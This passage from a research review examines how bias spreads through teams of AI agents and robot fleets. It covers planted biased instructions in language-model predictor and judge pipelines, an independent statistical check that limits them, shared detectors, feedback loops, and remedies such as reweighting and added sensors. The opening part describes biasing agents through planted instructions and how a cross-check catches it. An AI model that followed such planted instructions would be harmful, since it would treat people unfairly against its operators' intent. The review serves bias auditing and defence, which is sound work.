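For Gemini-3, the joint effect was almost double the sum. The results for the other models don't support Wu and colleagues' claim that similar patterns appear across models. GPT-5.4's excess is well within the margin of error, and for the other three models the joint effect was smaller than the sum. GPT-5.4's score mostly stayed near zero, though it reached 0.165 in a two-agent system. The data set has only 395 students, and the agents judged about a fifth of them, so changing one student from "fail" to "pass" can shift a single run's score by roughly 0.025.

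### Why an independent predictor helps, and when it fails

The statistical model learned from the same student records but never received the planted instruction. When it agreed with the language model about whether a student would pass, the system used the statistical model's probability. The system sent only disagreements to the judge. Planting the bias in Gemini-3's predictor gave an FBS of 0.476 in the two-agent system, which had no such check, and 0.077 with the check. The average FBS across the five models fell by 74%.

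The protection weakened when the judge had the same instruction. A biased predictor causes more disagreements, and those are exactly the cases that the judge decides. Suppose the predictor normally disagrees with the statistical model about 5% of students, and the judge takes the predictor's side in 20% of those cases. The predictor then overrules the statistical model for 1% of students. The possibilities are:

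- Biased predictor, fair judge: 30% disagreement × 20% = 6%
- Fair predictor, biased judge: 5% disagreement × 90% = 4.5%
- Both biased: 30% disagreement × 90% = 27%

In this invented example, the separate biases add 5 and 3.5 percentage points, but together they add 26. This kind of multiplication could explain Gemini-3's result. It would also explain why the judge's bias alone had so little effect, because the judge seldom had anything to decide. The two-agent system has no such gate, and Gemini-3's separate effects there added up to 0.704, while the joint effect was only 0.497, probably because a biased predictor had already changed most of the borderline cases.

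For a robot, the equivalent might be a lidar check that can override a planner working from camera images. The check is useful only if it fails on different people than the planner does. Two modules that rely on the same camera can make the same mistake, as can two suppliers' modules built on one underlying model. The independent module can also have its own bias. A statistical model trained on unequal school records will preserve the old inequality while blocking a new one, and that will count as a success under FBS.

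### Groups that don't behave like their members

Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, studied how discussion between agents affected the biases they already had. They built 20 teams of three different language models to predict people's incomes or credit risk, then compared each team's gap between men and women with its members' individual gaps. In one team, the members' gaps in accuracy were between 10.8 and 11.5 points, and the team's gap was over 13. In another, the members' gaps were between 9.5 and 10.9 points, and discussion reduced the team's gap to as little as 7.7.

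Across all the teams, the accuracy gap typically narrowed slightly, with a median change of -3% for income and -8% for credit. But in the worst 5% of comparisons it widened by at least 38% for income and 45% for credit, and in the worst 1% it more than doubled. The gap in precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) grew about tenfold in the worst cases.

Some of those extreme rises may have started from tiny gaps, and the tests covered so few people that chance could explain much of the change. The income test had 488 people. In a group half that size, five changed answers move the accuracy by two percentage points, which is about the size of the increase in the first team above. The finding that a team's bias can't be inferred from its members' biases still seems sound. So does the advice to test every team as a unit, since a maker who deploys only one team can't rely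 on the average across teams.

A group can even develop a preference that none of its members has. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had 24 copies of a model play a game. In each turn, two random agents each chose a letter, gaining points if the letters matched and losing some if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five turns and didn't know they were part of a larger group, but the whole population came to use the same letter.

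With a choice between Q and M, a Llama-3.1 agent with no memory picked them about equally often (49.2% and 50.8%), so a test of one agent before its first turn would have found no bias. Populations still tended to settle on M because of how agents reacted to failure. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third turn, M made up 56% of choices, and each successful match made it more popular.

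Ashery and colleagues studied conventions about letters and leave conventions about gender or race to future work. Delivery robots also need conventions, such as which of two robots gives way in a narrow passage and where it waits. If waiting on curb cuts happened to work well for the robots, a group might settle on it even if no robot preferred it at the start. To find out whether a group does this, a tester would have to let it run for many encounters and start it afresh several times.

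The researchers also tried to overturn settled conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. To convert the rest, these agents had to make up 2% of the population in one case and 67% in another. A few robots with a faulty setting could therefore have a large effect on a group or almost none, depending on the model.

### Agents that judge one another

Agents in a team often have to decide whose report to believe. In *From Single to Societal* (2025), language-model agents placed less trust in agents assigned male or white identities, and favoured agents from their own group. If a dispatcher agent knows whom each booking assistant represents, the same preference could affect who gets the next taxi.

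Mirza, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MALIBU Benchmark*, tested panels of agents that scored written answers and discussed their scores. The panels saw the same answer under different labels, for example as written by a woman or by a man. Panels built on GPT-4o mini and on DeepSeek-V3 both gave higher scores for creativity, accuracy, efficiency and reliability when the answer was labelled as a woman's. Answers labelled as an atheist's scored low for accuracy. A robot company that used such a panel to rank complaints from bystanders could answer some people sooner because of who they were.

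The benchmark doesn't compare a panel with a single judge, so it can't show whether discussion increased the bias or preserved it. Both models are now old.

Even a well-designed test can produce a false alarm if the tester misjudges the noise. An early draft of *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of agents in hiring, lending and medical triage, compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, and the researchers first took this for substantial disparity. But the range of six noisy numbers is naturally wider than the difference between two, and ordinary random variation alone gives a ratio of about 2.2. The researchers corrected the comparison, then planted a large bias to check that their test could detect one. Any audit of a team of agents should include both steps.

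### What changes with physical robots

All of these experiments with agents use text or tables. Allmendinger, Deck and Müller (2026), in *Where Are the Humans?*, reviewed 23 studies of fairness in systems of language-model agents and found mostly laboratory experiments and few field deployments. Their main search dates from January 2025, so it missed more recent work, but that work is no closer to physical robots. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* calls the consequences of unfair AI for robots underexplored, and it studies robots one at a time. No one seems to have published a measurement of bias spreading through a team of physical robots.

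Bias could spread less between robots than in the text experiments. Robots often exchange positions and speeds, which leave less room for stereotypes than an essay does, and a robot that receives a wrong message may be able to check it with its own sensors. Bias could also do more harm, since a robot has no time for four rounds of discussion and correcting a false message after a collision doesn't undo the damage.

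A small experiment would be more informative than another set of quiz questions. One robot watches a corner and warns a second robot, which can't see past a wall, that somebody is coming. A volunteer on foot and a volunteer in a wheelchair take turns approaching along the same line at the same speed. The tester records what the first robot detected, what it sent, and how far from the person the second robot stopped. The test is repeated enough times, with enough different volunteers, to measure any difference between the two groups.

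The tester then replaces the warning with a correct one written by hand. If the gap in stopping distance disappears, the fault was in the first robot or its message; if it remains, the tester examines the second robot's planner. Finally, the tester does a set of runs with the radio off to see how each robot pair performs without cooperating. Comparing these with the earlier runs shows whether the warning protects the wheelchair user as much as it protects the person on foot.

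## Tracing bias across shared models, fleets and people

Robots that never communicate with each other can still fail the same people, because they may use the same detector or learn from the same recordings. People who work with robots may also adopt their biases. Studies of physical robots provide the evidence that fleets learn together and that a robot's attention affects relations in a group. Most of the other evidence comes from commercial software, simulations and on-screen experiments, so applying it to robots is an inference.

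### One detector in many robots

Suppose three companies' delivery robots each fail to detect 10% of wheelchair users. If the misses are independent, all three robots miss 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% of them. If the robots share one detector and see each person in similar conditions, all three could miss the same 10%. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 wheelchair users who each meet all three robots.

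| Robots that miss the person | Independent detectors | One shared detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 729 people | 900 people |
| One | 243 | 0 |
| Two | 27 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 100 |

Both columns add up to 300 misses, so an audit of each robot's miss rate alone would show no difference. The shared detector puts fewer people at risk (100 instead of 271), but those 100 are at risk from every robot they meet.

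Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this overlap, which they call outcome homogenization:

homogenization = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' separate failure rates

A value of 1 is what independence predicts. The shared detector scores 0.1 / 0.001 = 100.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested whether sharing components raises this measure. They trained models on census records to predict outcomes such as employment and health insurance. Models trained on the same people's records generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on different people's records. The error rates were nearly identical, so accuracy figures would not have revealed the difference. The measure rose for individuals but stayed close to 1 for racial groups. An audit that only compares groups could therefore miss a person whom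 every system fails, such as a wheelchair user who pushes herself backward with her feet.

Sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects on how much models' failures overlapped. Failures overlapped less among image models built on CLIP than among models trained from scratch on one collection of celebrity photographs, perhaps because CLIP had learned from far more varied pictures. Among the models built on CLIP, failures overlapped more in those that left CLIP unchanged and added a small classifier than in those that retrained it. A tester should therefore find out which shared model each robot maker uses and how much the maker retrained it.

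Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied commercial systems for recognising speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of text. On one set of 2,000 spoken commands, Microsoft's system failed 21.7% of the time, IBM's 25.9% and Google's 47.2%. If these failures were independent, all three systems would have failed on 2.7% of the commands, but they did so on 12.9%. When Microsoft's system failed, the other two also failed 59% of the time, compared with 12% under independence. A person whose home robot can't understand them may therefore gain little by buying another brand. The systems date from 2020 to 2022, and the test counted recordings rather than people.

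The ratio needs to be read alongside the rate of joint failure. On another set of commands, all three systems failed together just 1% of the time, but their separate error rates were so low that the ratio was about 260.

When a system improved, the benefit often went to people whom other systems already served. Cases that every other system got wrong made up 27% of the errors a system could have fixed, but only about 10% of those it did fix. One Amazon update corrected 78 cases that all three systems had gotten wrong, but created 78 new cases that all three got wrong.

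Toups and colleagues also compared two skin-disease models with two dermatologists. On the darkest skin tones, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than if their errors were independent, and 1.5 points less often on the lightest. The dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models' overall, but their overlap did not vary significantly with skin tone.

### Shared faults or hard cases

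Systems can fail together without sharing anything, simply because some cases are hard. Suppose three unrelated detectors each miss 5% of wheelchair users by day and 30% at dusk, and a fifth of encounters happen at dusk. Each detector's average miss rate is 10%. Even if the misses are independent at any given time of day, all three detectors miss

0.8 × 0.05³ + 0.2 × 0.30³ ≈ 0.55%

of wheelchair users, which is 5.5 times the rate that the averages predict. That is slightly more than the ratio for the 2,000 spoken commands.

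Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that adjusting for question difficulty removed much of the apparent overlap between 72 language models, and sometimes reversed it. But if every model in a comparison has the same blind spot, the questions they all get wrong will look hard, and the adjustment can hide the shared flaw.

If human viewers or a lidar sensor can easily find a wheelchair user whom all of a robot tester's detectors missed, the detectors probably share a fault. Toups and colleagues noted that people had no trouble labelling the facial expressions that all three commercial systems got wrong.

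A small test can show whether robots from two makers tend to miss the same people. A tester could stage the same 200 encounters for each robot. If each robot missed 20 people and their failures were independent, they would both miss about two of the same people. If they both missed 15 of the same people, their failures would overlap more than chance would explain, and running the test in steady light would rule out dusk as the reason.

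### The case against monoculture, and the reply

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop. One cause, according to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), is that few organisations have the resources to build their own systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that agents built on the same few foundation models may share biases and security weaknesses.

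*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) argues that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens. Its model has two firms hiring from one pool of candidates, but it also fits two rescue services competing to find survivors. In the rescue example, one of three collapsed buildings contains a survivor, and each service has a robot that can search one building. The robots choose in random order, and the second must pick a different building from the first. Each service can rank the buildings with its own software, which puts the right one first 57% of the time, or buy a shared program that does so 61% of the time. The figures below come from the Mallows model, a standard way of generating imperfect rankings.

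| Who uses the shared program | Service 1 finds the survivor | Service 2 finds the survivor | Either finds the survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 44.2% | 44.2% | 88.4% |
| Service 1 only | 46.5% | 43.0% | 89.5% |
| Both | 43.9% | 43.9% | 87.7% |

Each service improves its own chance of finding the survivor by buying the program, whether or not its rival does. But if both buy it, the survivor is less likely to be found than if neither had. When the first robot chooses the wrong building, a second robot with its own software chooses independently, whereas one with the shared program can only take the next building on the same faulty list. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on how the ranking errors behave, choices that benefit each firm can produce a worse joint result however accurate the firms' own rankings are.

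The loss in this example is small, and a much better shared program would raise everyone's chances. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) models a hiring market and also concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether firms use one algorithm or many. The same argument applies to taxis and rescue robots, which can serve only so many people at once, but not to detection, because detecting one pedestrian doesn't prevent a vehicle from detecting another. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that when each firm takes everyone above a fixed score, using different algorithms gives more people at least one acceptance.

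Variety among models helps someone buying a home robot, who needs only one brand that understands them. But a pedestrian needs every passing robot to detect them, so variety may just spread the danger more widely.

Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every outcome depends on one algorithm. If three robot makers shared a detector, they would all learn something about their machines from one thorough test of it on wheelchair users, and one correction could improve all three fleets. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) describes the same advantage for insurers that adopt a corrected model.

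This advantage disappears if makers don't know what their robots contain. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of security in robots built on foundation models, these robots increasingly rely on third-party components and often lack records of model updates. A shared detector is easier to defend when its supplier publishes how often it misses people in each group and every maker can tell which version it has installed. Who should answer for a fault is a separate question that belongs with the decision to deploy.

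### Fleets that learn from their own records

Fleet learning already happens with physical robots. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which doesn't test for bias, 96 robots collected 9,834 episodes in one run, and their successes and failures were used for further learning.

Pooling records across robots could help people whom robots rarely meet. A robot that meets two wheelchair users a week would take almost ten years to record 1,000 encounters, but 96 such robots together would take about five weeks.

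Pooling can also leave a minority worse off. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a loop in which a central learner keeps a new policy only if it outperforms the old one in tests. Suppose 1% of test encounters involve wheelchair users. If an update raises the success rate from 98% to 98.5% for people on foot but lowers it from 90% to 80% for wheelchair users, the overall rate rises from 97.9% to 98.3%, and the learner keeps the update. Londoño and colleagues describe how training tends to favour better-represented groups in this way because doing so improves overall performance. The acceptance test should therefore have a separate pass mark for each group.

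A robot's choices also affect what it can learn. *Persistent self-supervised learning principle* (2016) describes this problem in a drone that learned to avoid obstacles, since the way it flew influenced which training samples it collected. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed a more serious version in software that decides where to send police. A patrol robot could get into the same loop:

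1. The robot starts with equal numbers of incident records from districts A and B, so it divides its visits equally.
2. It finds an incident on 10% of its visits to A and 11% of its visits to B.
3. It adds these incidents to its records, which now contain slightly more from B.
4. It divides its next visits in proportion to the records, so B gets more visits and produces still more records.

| Share of visits to B | New records from A per 1,000 visits | New records from B per 1,000 visits | B's share of new records |
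|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 55 | 52% |
| 60% | 40 | 66 | 62% |
| 90% | 10 | 99 | 91% |

B's share of new records is always a little higher than its share of visits, so its share of visits keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that B gets all the visits in the long run, even though its incident rate is only one percentage point higher. If the two rates are equal, the split settles at a level that depends on the starting records and luck, so the software can keep sending more visits to one district indefinitely.

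In a simulation using data from Oakland, California, the busier of two districts should have received 57% of the police but eventually received all of them. Adding incidents that residents reported reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

The correction is to discard a larger share of the records from places the robot visits more often. When 90% of visits go to B, the robot randomly discards 90% of B's new records and 10% of A's. On average, it keeps 9.9 of the 99 from B and 9 of the 10 from A, which restores the true ratio of 11 to 10. Weighting each record by 1 divided by the district's share of visits gives the same ratio without discarding data. In the Oakland simulation, the correction brought the split close to the right level without changing the prediction software.

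Neither version works for a place the robot never visits, so some visits should be random. The correction also depends on the robot recording incidents accurately. Suppose both districts really have incidents on 10% of visits, but the robot raises false alarms on another 10% of its visits to B. Even with the correction, B gets two-thirds of the visits. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy might fail if records don't match the true rates, so a tester should first compare false-alarm rates across groups.

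The same loop could affect a robot that helps people. A station robot that waits wherever it has carried the most luggage might gradually stop waiting at the step-free entrance that disabled passengers use. Reweighting would help there, but it can't supply missing records. If a fleet retrains its detector only on people the detector has already found, the data won't include the people it missed, and somebody has to label them by hand.

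### People who take on a machine's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image model on those answers, and it classified 65% of sets as more sad. Finally, 50 other people gave their own answer for each set and then saw the model's output. They had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the model. While working with it they averaged 56.3%, and in the last block of trials they reached 61.4%. Because they gave their first answer to each set before seeing the model's output, they had learned its bias and were not simply copying it.

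The model exaggerated the original bias because people's answers were inconsistent. Another version, trained on correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad", kept a bias of 3 points. A version trained on random answers with the same 3-point bias labelled every set of faces "more sad", because always choosing the more common answer is the best strategy when the faces don't help predict it. A robot that learned from guards' inconsistent judgements about who looks suspicious could exaggerate a small bias in the same way.

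People who saw other people's answers instead of the model's did not become significantly more biased, but the comparison isn't quite fair because only 55% of the human answers were "more sad", so there was less bias to pass on. When the researchers presented the model's answers as a person's, participants answered "more sad" 55.3% of the time in the last block, compared with 61.4% when the answers were labelled as the model's.

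By contrast, when people judged the direction of moving dots, working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. An algorithm that overstated rightward movement by 25 points shifted people's own estimates by about 2 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large.

Glickman and Sharot also used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to test social judgements. White men made up 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After viewing these pictures, people picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32% beforehand. A control group that viewed abstract patterns showed no rise. *Unconscious Other’s Impression Changer* found that biased output from emotion-reading software changed people's impressions of others.

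All these experiments used screens, and Glickman and Sharot don't know how long the effects last. Their main experiment also didn't complete the feedback loop, because nobody trained a new model on the last participants' answers. A guard who has learned a security robot's bias could confirm more of its alerts, and the loop would be complete if the maker then used those confirmations as training data. To check whether guards pick up the bias, a tester could have them judge the same recorded scenes before and after a month with the robot, without seeing its alerts, and compare their judgements of each group of people.

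### Unequal attention in a group

The evidence on groups does come from physical robots. In *Robot Assisted Tower Construction*, Jung, DiFranzo and colleagues (2018) asked 62 pairs of people to build a tower from 20 blocks that a robot arm handed out one at a time. Some pairs got ten blocks each, while in others the person on the right got 13 and the person on the left got seven. A researcher secretly controlled the arm, but participants believed the arm was choosing whoever could best help the team.

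Pairs with unequal shares were less satisfied with their relationship, scoring 5.65 out of 7 on average compared with 6.16 for pairs with equal shares (p = 0.006). Tower height did not differ significantly, so a company that measured only output would have missed the effect. Unequal pay may explain part of the effect. Bonuses depended on the number of blocks, and before asking about the relationship, the researchers paid one partner $6 and the other $2, or $4 each if their shares were equal. Paying everyone the same would make the test better.

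*Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions* (2024), which draws on the tower study and the *Tetris* experiment, reports that people who received more from a machine felt empowered over their teammates. If a robot consistently favoured nondisabled workers, their disabled colleagues could lose status as well as the robot's help, though neither experiment tested this.

A robot's gaze can have similar effects. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) summarises an experiment with pairs of men in which a robot travel agent used its gaze to treat each man as an addressee, a bystander or an overhearer. The men it acknowledged liked it more, and addressees who joined in felt more like part of a group. In another experiment, groups felt closer when a robot brought in a third person the other two had left out.

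*Beyond Attention* (Arlinghaus, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) describes practice job interviews that the humanoid robot Ameca gave to 35 international students, who stood in groups of five. The robot used gaze-tracking software to choose whom to question. A student's position in the group strongly predicted how much attention the robot gave them, while gender, age, height and skill in German had no significant effect on their own. With only 35 students, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between demographic groups.

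Students felt much more excluded once they received less than about 11% of the robot's attention, roughly half of an equal share. They also tried to make up for the robot's fault themselves, by encouraging neglected members to speak or saying that they would step back next time so others could take part.

A bias toward certain positions can become indirect discrimination if some people can't choose where to be. A wheelchair user, for example, may have to stay at the end of a row because the free space is there. Arlinghaus and colleagues propose that the robot count how often it has addressed each person and then turn to whoever it has addressed least, much like the minimum-share method for dividing help. This works only if the robot detects everyone's face. A tester should therefore rotate people through the positions, include someone seated, and ask each person privately how they felt about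 the robot and about one another.

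## Reducing bias and checking that the remedy works

Once an audit has traced a gap to one module, engineers can try to close it there. They can train a detector on more examples or add another sensor, correct how the robot has learned to move, limit the information its planner receives, or leave some decisions to people. Person detection has the best before-and-after measurements. For remedies at later stages, the evidence is mostly theoretical or comes from small experiments.

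### More examples of the people a detector misses

Training on more pictures of children would address only some of the likely reasons that detectors miss them. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), Brandão points out that only 18% of people in France were under 15 in 2018, and that many children are in school during working hours, so street images contain few of them. Children are also small, and they run, play and bend down more than adults do. More pictures would help with the shortage and the unusual postures, but less with size, because a small, distant figure takes up few pixels.

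Since wheelchair users are rare in street images, engineers can make artificial pictures instead. *WheelPose* describes how:

1. Take recordings of people's movements, or generate movements from written descriptions.
2. Fix the figure's legs to a wheelchair and add small random leg movements.
3. Place the figures in a game engine with varied lighting, backgrounds and obstacles.
4. Let the software draw the boxes, since it already has everyone's position.

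The team made 70,000 images for each version of its dataset and further trained an existing detector on them. It then tested the detector on 2,464 real pictures of wheelchair users from 84 YouTube videos. The table gives average precision.

| Further training | Average over overlap levels from 50% to 95% | 50% overlap | 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 71.5% | 28.5% |
| Artificial people without wheelchairs | 31.0% | 63.6% | 25.1% |
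| Artificial wheelchair users | 69.5% | 90.8% | 82.8% |

In the middle row, which serves as a control, artificial pictures of people without wheelchairs made the detector worse. The improvement therefore probably came from the wheelchairs and seated postures. Most of the improvement was at the stricter overlap level, which suggests that the original detector often found the person but drew the box around them inaccurately.

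For the smallest figures, average precision rose only from 0% to 3.2%, so a car would still have trouble detecting wheelchair users far down the road. The artificial figures all have four limbs, and the test videos show activities such as basketball and dancing, so performance on streets has to be tested separately. Making the artificial data more realistic helped little, if at all. Photographs as backgrounds gave worse results than simple textures, and removing the movements that human evaluators rated lowest helped only 0.4 points more than removing the same number at random.

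### Giving some examples more weight

Engineers can also make better use of the pictures they have. During training, software adds up the detector's errors and adjusts the detector to reduce the total, so a large group affects the result more than a small one. Reweighting multiplies the errors on the smaller group:

total error = error on group A + w × error on group B + error on everything else

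Wilson and colleagues tried this with lighter-skinned people as group A and darker-skinned people as group B. The training images had about 3.5 times as many people in group A. These are the average precision scores at 75% overlap:

| Weight w | Lighter-skinned people | Darker-skinned people | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 53.5% | 6.3 |
| 2 | 60.8% | 55.7% | 5.1 |
| 3 | 63.4% | 58.3% | 5.1 |
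| 5 | 63.0% | 57.3% | 5.7 |
| 10 | 62.1% | 56.3% | 5.8 |

Tripling the weight improved the scores for both groups. The team trained the detector ten times at each weight, and both gains are much larger than the variation between runs. The gap between the groups narrowed from 6.3 points to 5.1, but that change is no larger than the variation between runs, so it is not clear that reweighting made the detector fairer.

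Giving darker-skinned people extra weight also increases the total weight of people relative to the background, which may be why both groups benefited. Tripling everyone's weight would test that explanation. The method also needs a skin-tone label for everyone in the weighted groups, and very high weights can make a detector depend too much on a few pictures. All these scores come from the same 100 darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues conservatively estimate that confirming a 5-point gap would require about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people.

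### Adding a sensor

A second sensor helps if it finds people the first one misses. Suppose a camera detector misses 30% of adults and 50% of children, about the same 20-point gap that Li and colleagues measured on average, and a lidar module finds 90% of those missed adults and 80% of those missed children. If the robot responds to either sensor, it misses

adults: 0.30 × 0.10 = 3%

children: 0.50 × 0.20 = 10%

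The gap between the miss rates for children and adults falls from 20 percentage points to 7, but the ratio of the children's rate to the adults' rises from 1.7 to 3.3. Everyone is much safer, so a tester who looked only at the ratio would reject a good remedy.

The rates in this example are invented, and no one seems to have published figures by group from before and after adding lidar or thermal cameras. A vehicle that responds to either sensor also responds to both sensors' false alarms, and needless braking can hurt someone following close behind. A thermal camera works in the dark, but people stand out less on a hot day, and a wheelchair at the same temperature as the street may hardly show up. Detectors that use new sensors also need balanced training data. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* cites research in which detectors that combine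 camera and thermal images generalised poorly because of dataset imbalance.

### Correcting how a robot has learned to move

If a robot has copied people's habit of leaving some pedestrians less room, a better sensor won't help. Hurtado and colleagues' *From Learning to Relearning* proposes that the robot log its own behaviour, including its distance from people, its speed and any collisions. Software sorts the encounters into clusters of similar behaviour and checks whether any cluster is strongly associated with a protected characteristic. If one is, the robot retrains with a penalty. A simple version would be

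new reward = usual reward − λ × max(0, D − u)

where D is the strength of the association, u is the most the maker allows and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a robot logs 1,000 encounters, 50 of them with wheelchair users. The software finds a cluster of 100 very close passes, 20 of them with wheelchair users. Their share of the close passes is 20%, four times their 5% share of all encounters, so D = 4. Because this is above the limit of 2, the penalty applies until the robot changes its behaviour.

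The robot could also avoid the penalty by passing everyone too closely. The cluster would then contain all 1,000 encounters, wheelchair users' share of it would be 5%, and D would fall to 1. The reward therefore also has to depend on the robot keeping a safe distance from everyone.

The method also requires data on which group each person belongs to, which a robot on the street seldom has. Hurtado and colleagues suggest that unusual clusters could trigger an alarm for people to investigate, but a very small group may never form a cluster. The evidence so far consists of worked scenarios, such as a cleaning robot in a shopping mall. A maker that tries the method should retrain the robot away from the public and release the result as a new version, because an audit doesn't cover changes in the robot's behaviour afterwards.

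Some cases are simpler, such as the navigation model that kept robots farther from women. Gender was an explicit input, so engineers could remove it and retrain the model.

Planning constraints offer more direct control. *From Learning to Relearning* recommends constrained Q-learning, in which the robot estimates the long-term reward of each action and takes the best one that satisfies a set of rules. Suppose squeezing past a wheelchair user at 40 cm has an estimated reward of 9, and waiting and then passing at 90 cm has one of 7. With a minimum distance of 80 cm, the robot waits, however high the reward for squeezing past. If the robot were only penalized for passing too close, a large enough reward could outweigh the penalty.

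Constraints fail when no action satisfies them. In a narrow passage, a robot that must keep 80 cm from everyone may stop and block a wheelchair user. The constraints need a fallback, such as backing out to the last wide point. Constraints also protect only people the robot has detected.

### Limiting what the planner receives

Removing personal details from a scene description prevents a planner built on a language model from reacting to them. In the yielding test, models on average yielded more often when the scene included no personal details. The researchers see this as a reason to try filters that remove such details, though they didn't test one. Filtering can also backfire, since Mistral yielded less often when the scene didn't mention gender than when it described a man or a woman.

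Deleting words such as "woman" or "Muslim" removes only direct mentions. As Londoño and colleagues explain, a model can still pick up a characteristic from other information. Suppose one pedestrian in ten belongs to a religious minority, and that 60% of its members wear a headscarf, compared with 2% of everyone else. The share of people in headscarves who belong to the minority is

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 77%

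so a caption that mentions a headscarf still gives a strong clue. A place can be just as revealing, since someone outside a care home is more likely to be old, and a walking frame suggests both age and disability. A vision-language model gets all these clues from the picture. Blurring the person enough to hide them could also hide whether that person has stepped off the curb.

Removing every clue would also make the robot worse at accommodating people. A robot that ignores a wheelchair can't leave room for it or predict how it will move. *From Learning to Relearning* gives the example of a robot that guides visitors through a shopping mall. If it can't recognise that a visitor has limited mobility, it may set a pace that exhausts them or causes an accident.

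The best compromise is often to tell the planner what a person needs without saying who they are:

| What the robot has found out | What the route planner should receive |
|---|---|
| The person uses a powered wheelchair | Needs a clear path 90 cm wide, without steps |
| The person is blind | Needs a sound before the robot moves |
| The person is 80 years old | Walks at 0.8 metres per second, as measured |
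| The person is a Muslim woman | Nothing |

A person's need can still reveal a disability, so a module that decides whom to serve first should receive that information only if it affects the decision. An auditor can then use a paired test to check whether the robot gives lower priority to people who need step-free routes. The auditor will need group labels for this test, but the maker can store them outside the robot.

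### Randomising personal details

*Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, published in January 2026, tests a different way to hide personal details. In its main experiment, a robot had to take a confidential document about maternity, holiday or sick leave to one of two human-resources officers whose offices were equally far away. A vision-language model received a map of each route and a profile of each officer. Tom was 25 and Asian, and Mary was 55 and American. Over 100 runs, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1 consistently chose Mary, which would have given her more of the work.

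The researchers suggest that the models took Mary's age, gender and background as signs of experience. The two profiles differed in all three, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Mary was also always the second officer, and the sample answer in the prompt chose the second officer. Swapping the profiles would have been an easy way to check whether this affected the results.

The remedy randomly changes each detail before the model receives it. For example, the first officer's name might stay "Tom" with a probability of 70% and become "Mary" with a probability of 30%. This is a form of differential privacy, which adds enough randomness that an output reveals little about any one person. The study measures unfairness as

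L = ln(largest expected workload / smallest expected workload)

which is 0 when the work is equal and 2.2 when one officer gets 90% of it. Under certain conditions, L can't exceed the privacy setting ε. For one detail that stays true with probability p,

ε = ln(p / (1 − p))

To see how this works, imagine a model that always picks the name Mary and tosses a coin if both profiles have the same name. If each name stays true 70% of the time, the real Mary's share of the documents is

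0.7 × 0.7 + ½ × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 70%

instead of 100%. At 50%, the names carry no information and each officer gets half the work. The guarantee weakens as the number of details grows. One detail at 70% limits the ratio of workloads to 2.3, but three details randomised separately limit it only to (0.7 / 0.3)³, or about 12.7.

In the experiment, the workload became more even as the randomness increased. This is also evidence that the profiles mattered, because changing them would not have corrected a simple preference for the second officer. Each setting had only 50 samples, so an even split has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

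Randomising personal details may suit repeated chores, where unfair choices can average out, but not decisions that could injure someone. If a car's planner yields less often to people described as paralysed, randomly describing other pedestrians that way moves some of the danger to them. False details also stop a robot from accommodating people, because if it takes a wheelchair user for someone on foot 30% of the time, it will plan the wrong path 30% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that strong privacy can harm tasks that need information about groups. If a detail is irrelevant, deleting it is simpler than randomising it.

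The proof also assumes that the sensitive details are unrelated to everything else the planner receives, which is rarely true of clothing or place. Adding randomness to other information can even create a gap between groups. In a robot version of the paper's example, a robot helps group A in the morning and group B in the afternoon, so both get equal help. If a randomised clock makes the robot act as though it were morning 80% of the time, group A gets 80% of the help.

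### Choosing the rule, and guarding it

People reasonably disagree about whom a robot should help first, so better data can't settle every question of fairness. *Designing for Disagreement* (Ng, 2026) proposes that an organisation approve a short list of rules, such as "most urgent first" or "first come, first served". Authorised staff would choose one for a particular shift or place. Everyone else could challenge what happens to them but couldn't change the rule.

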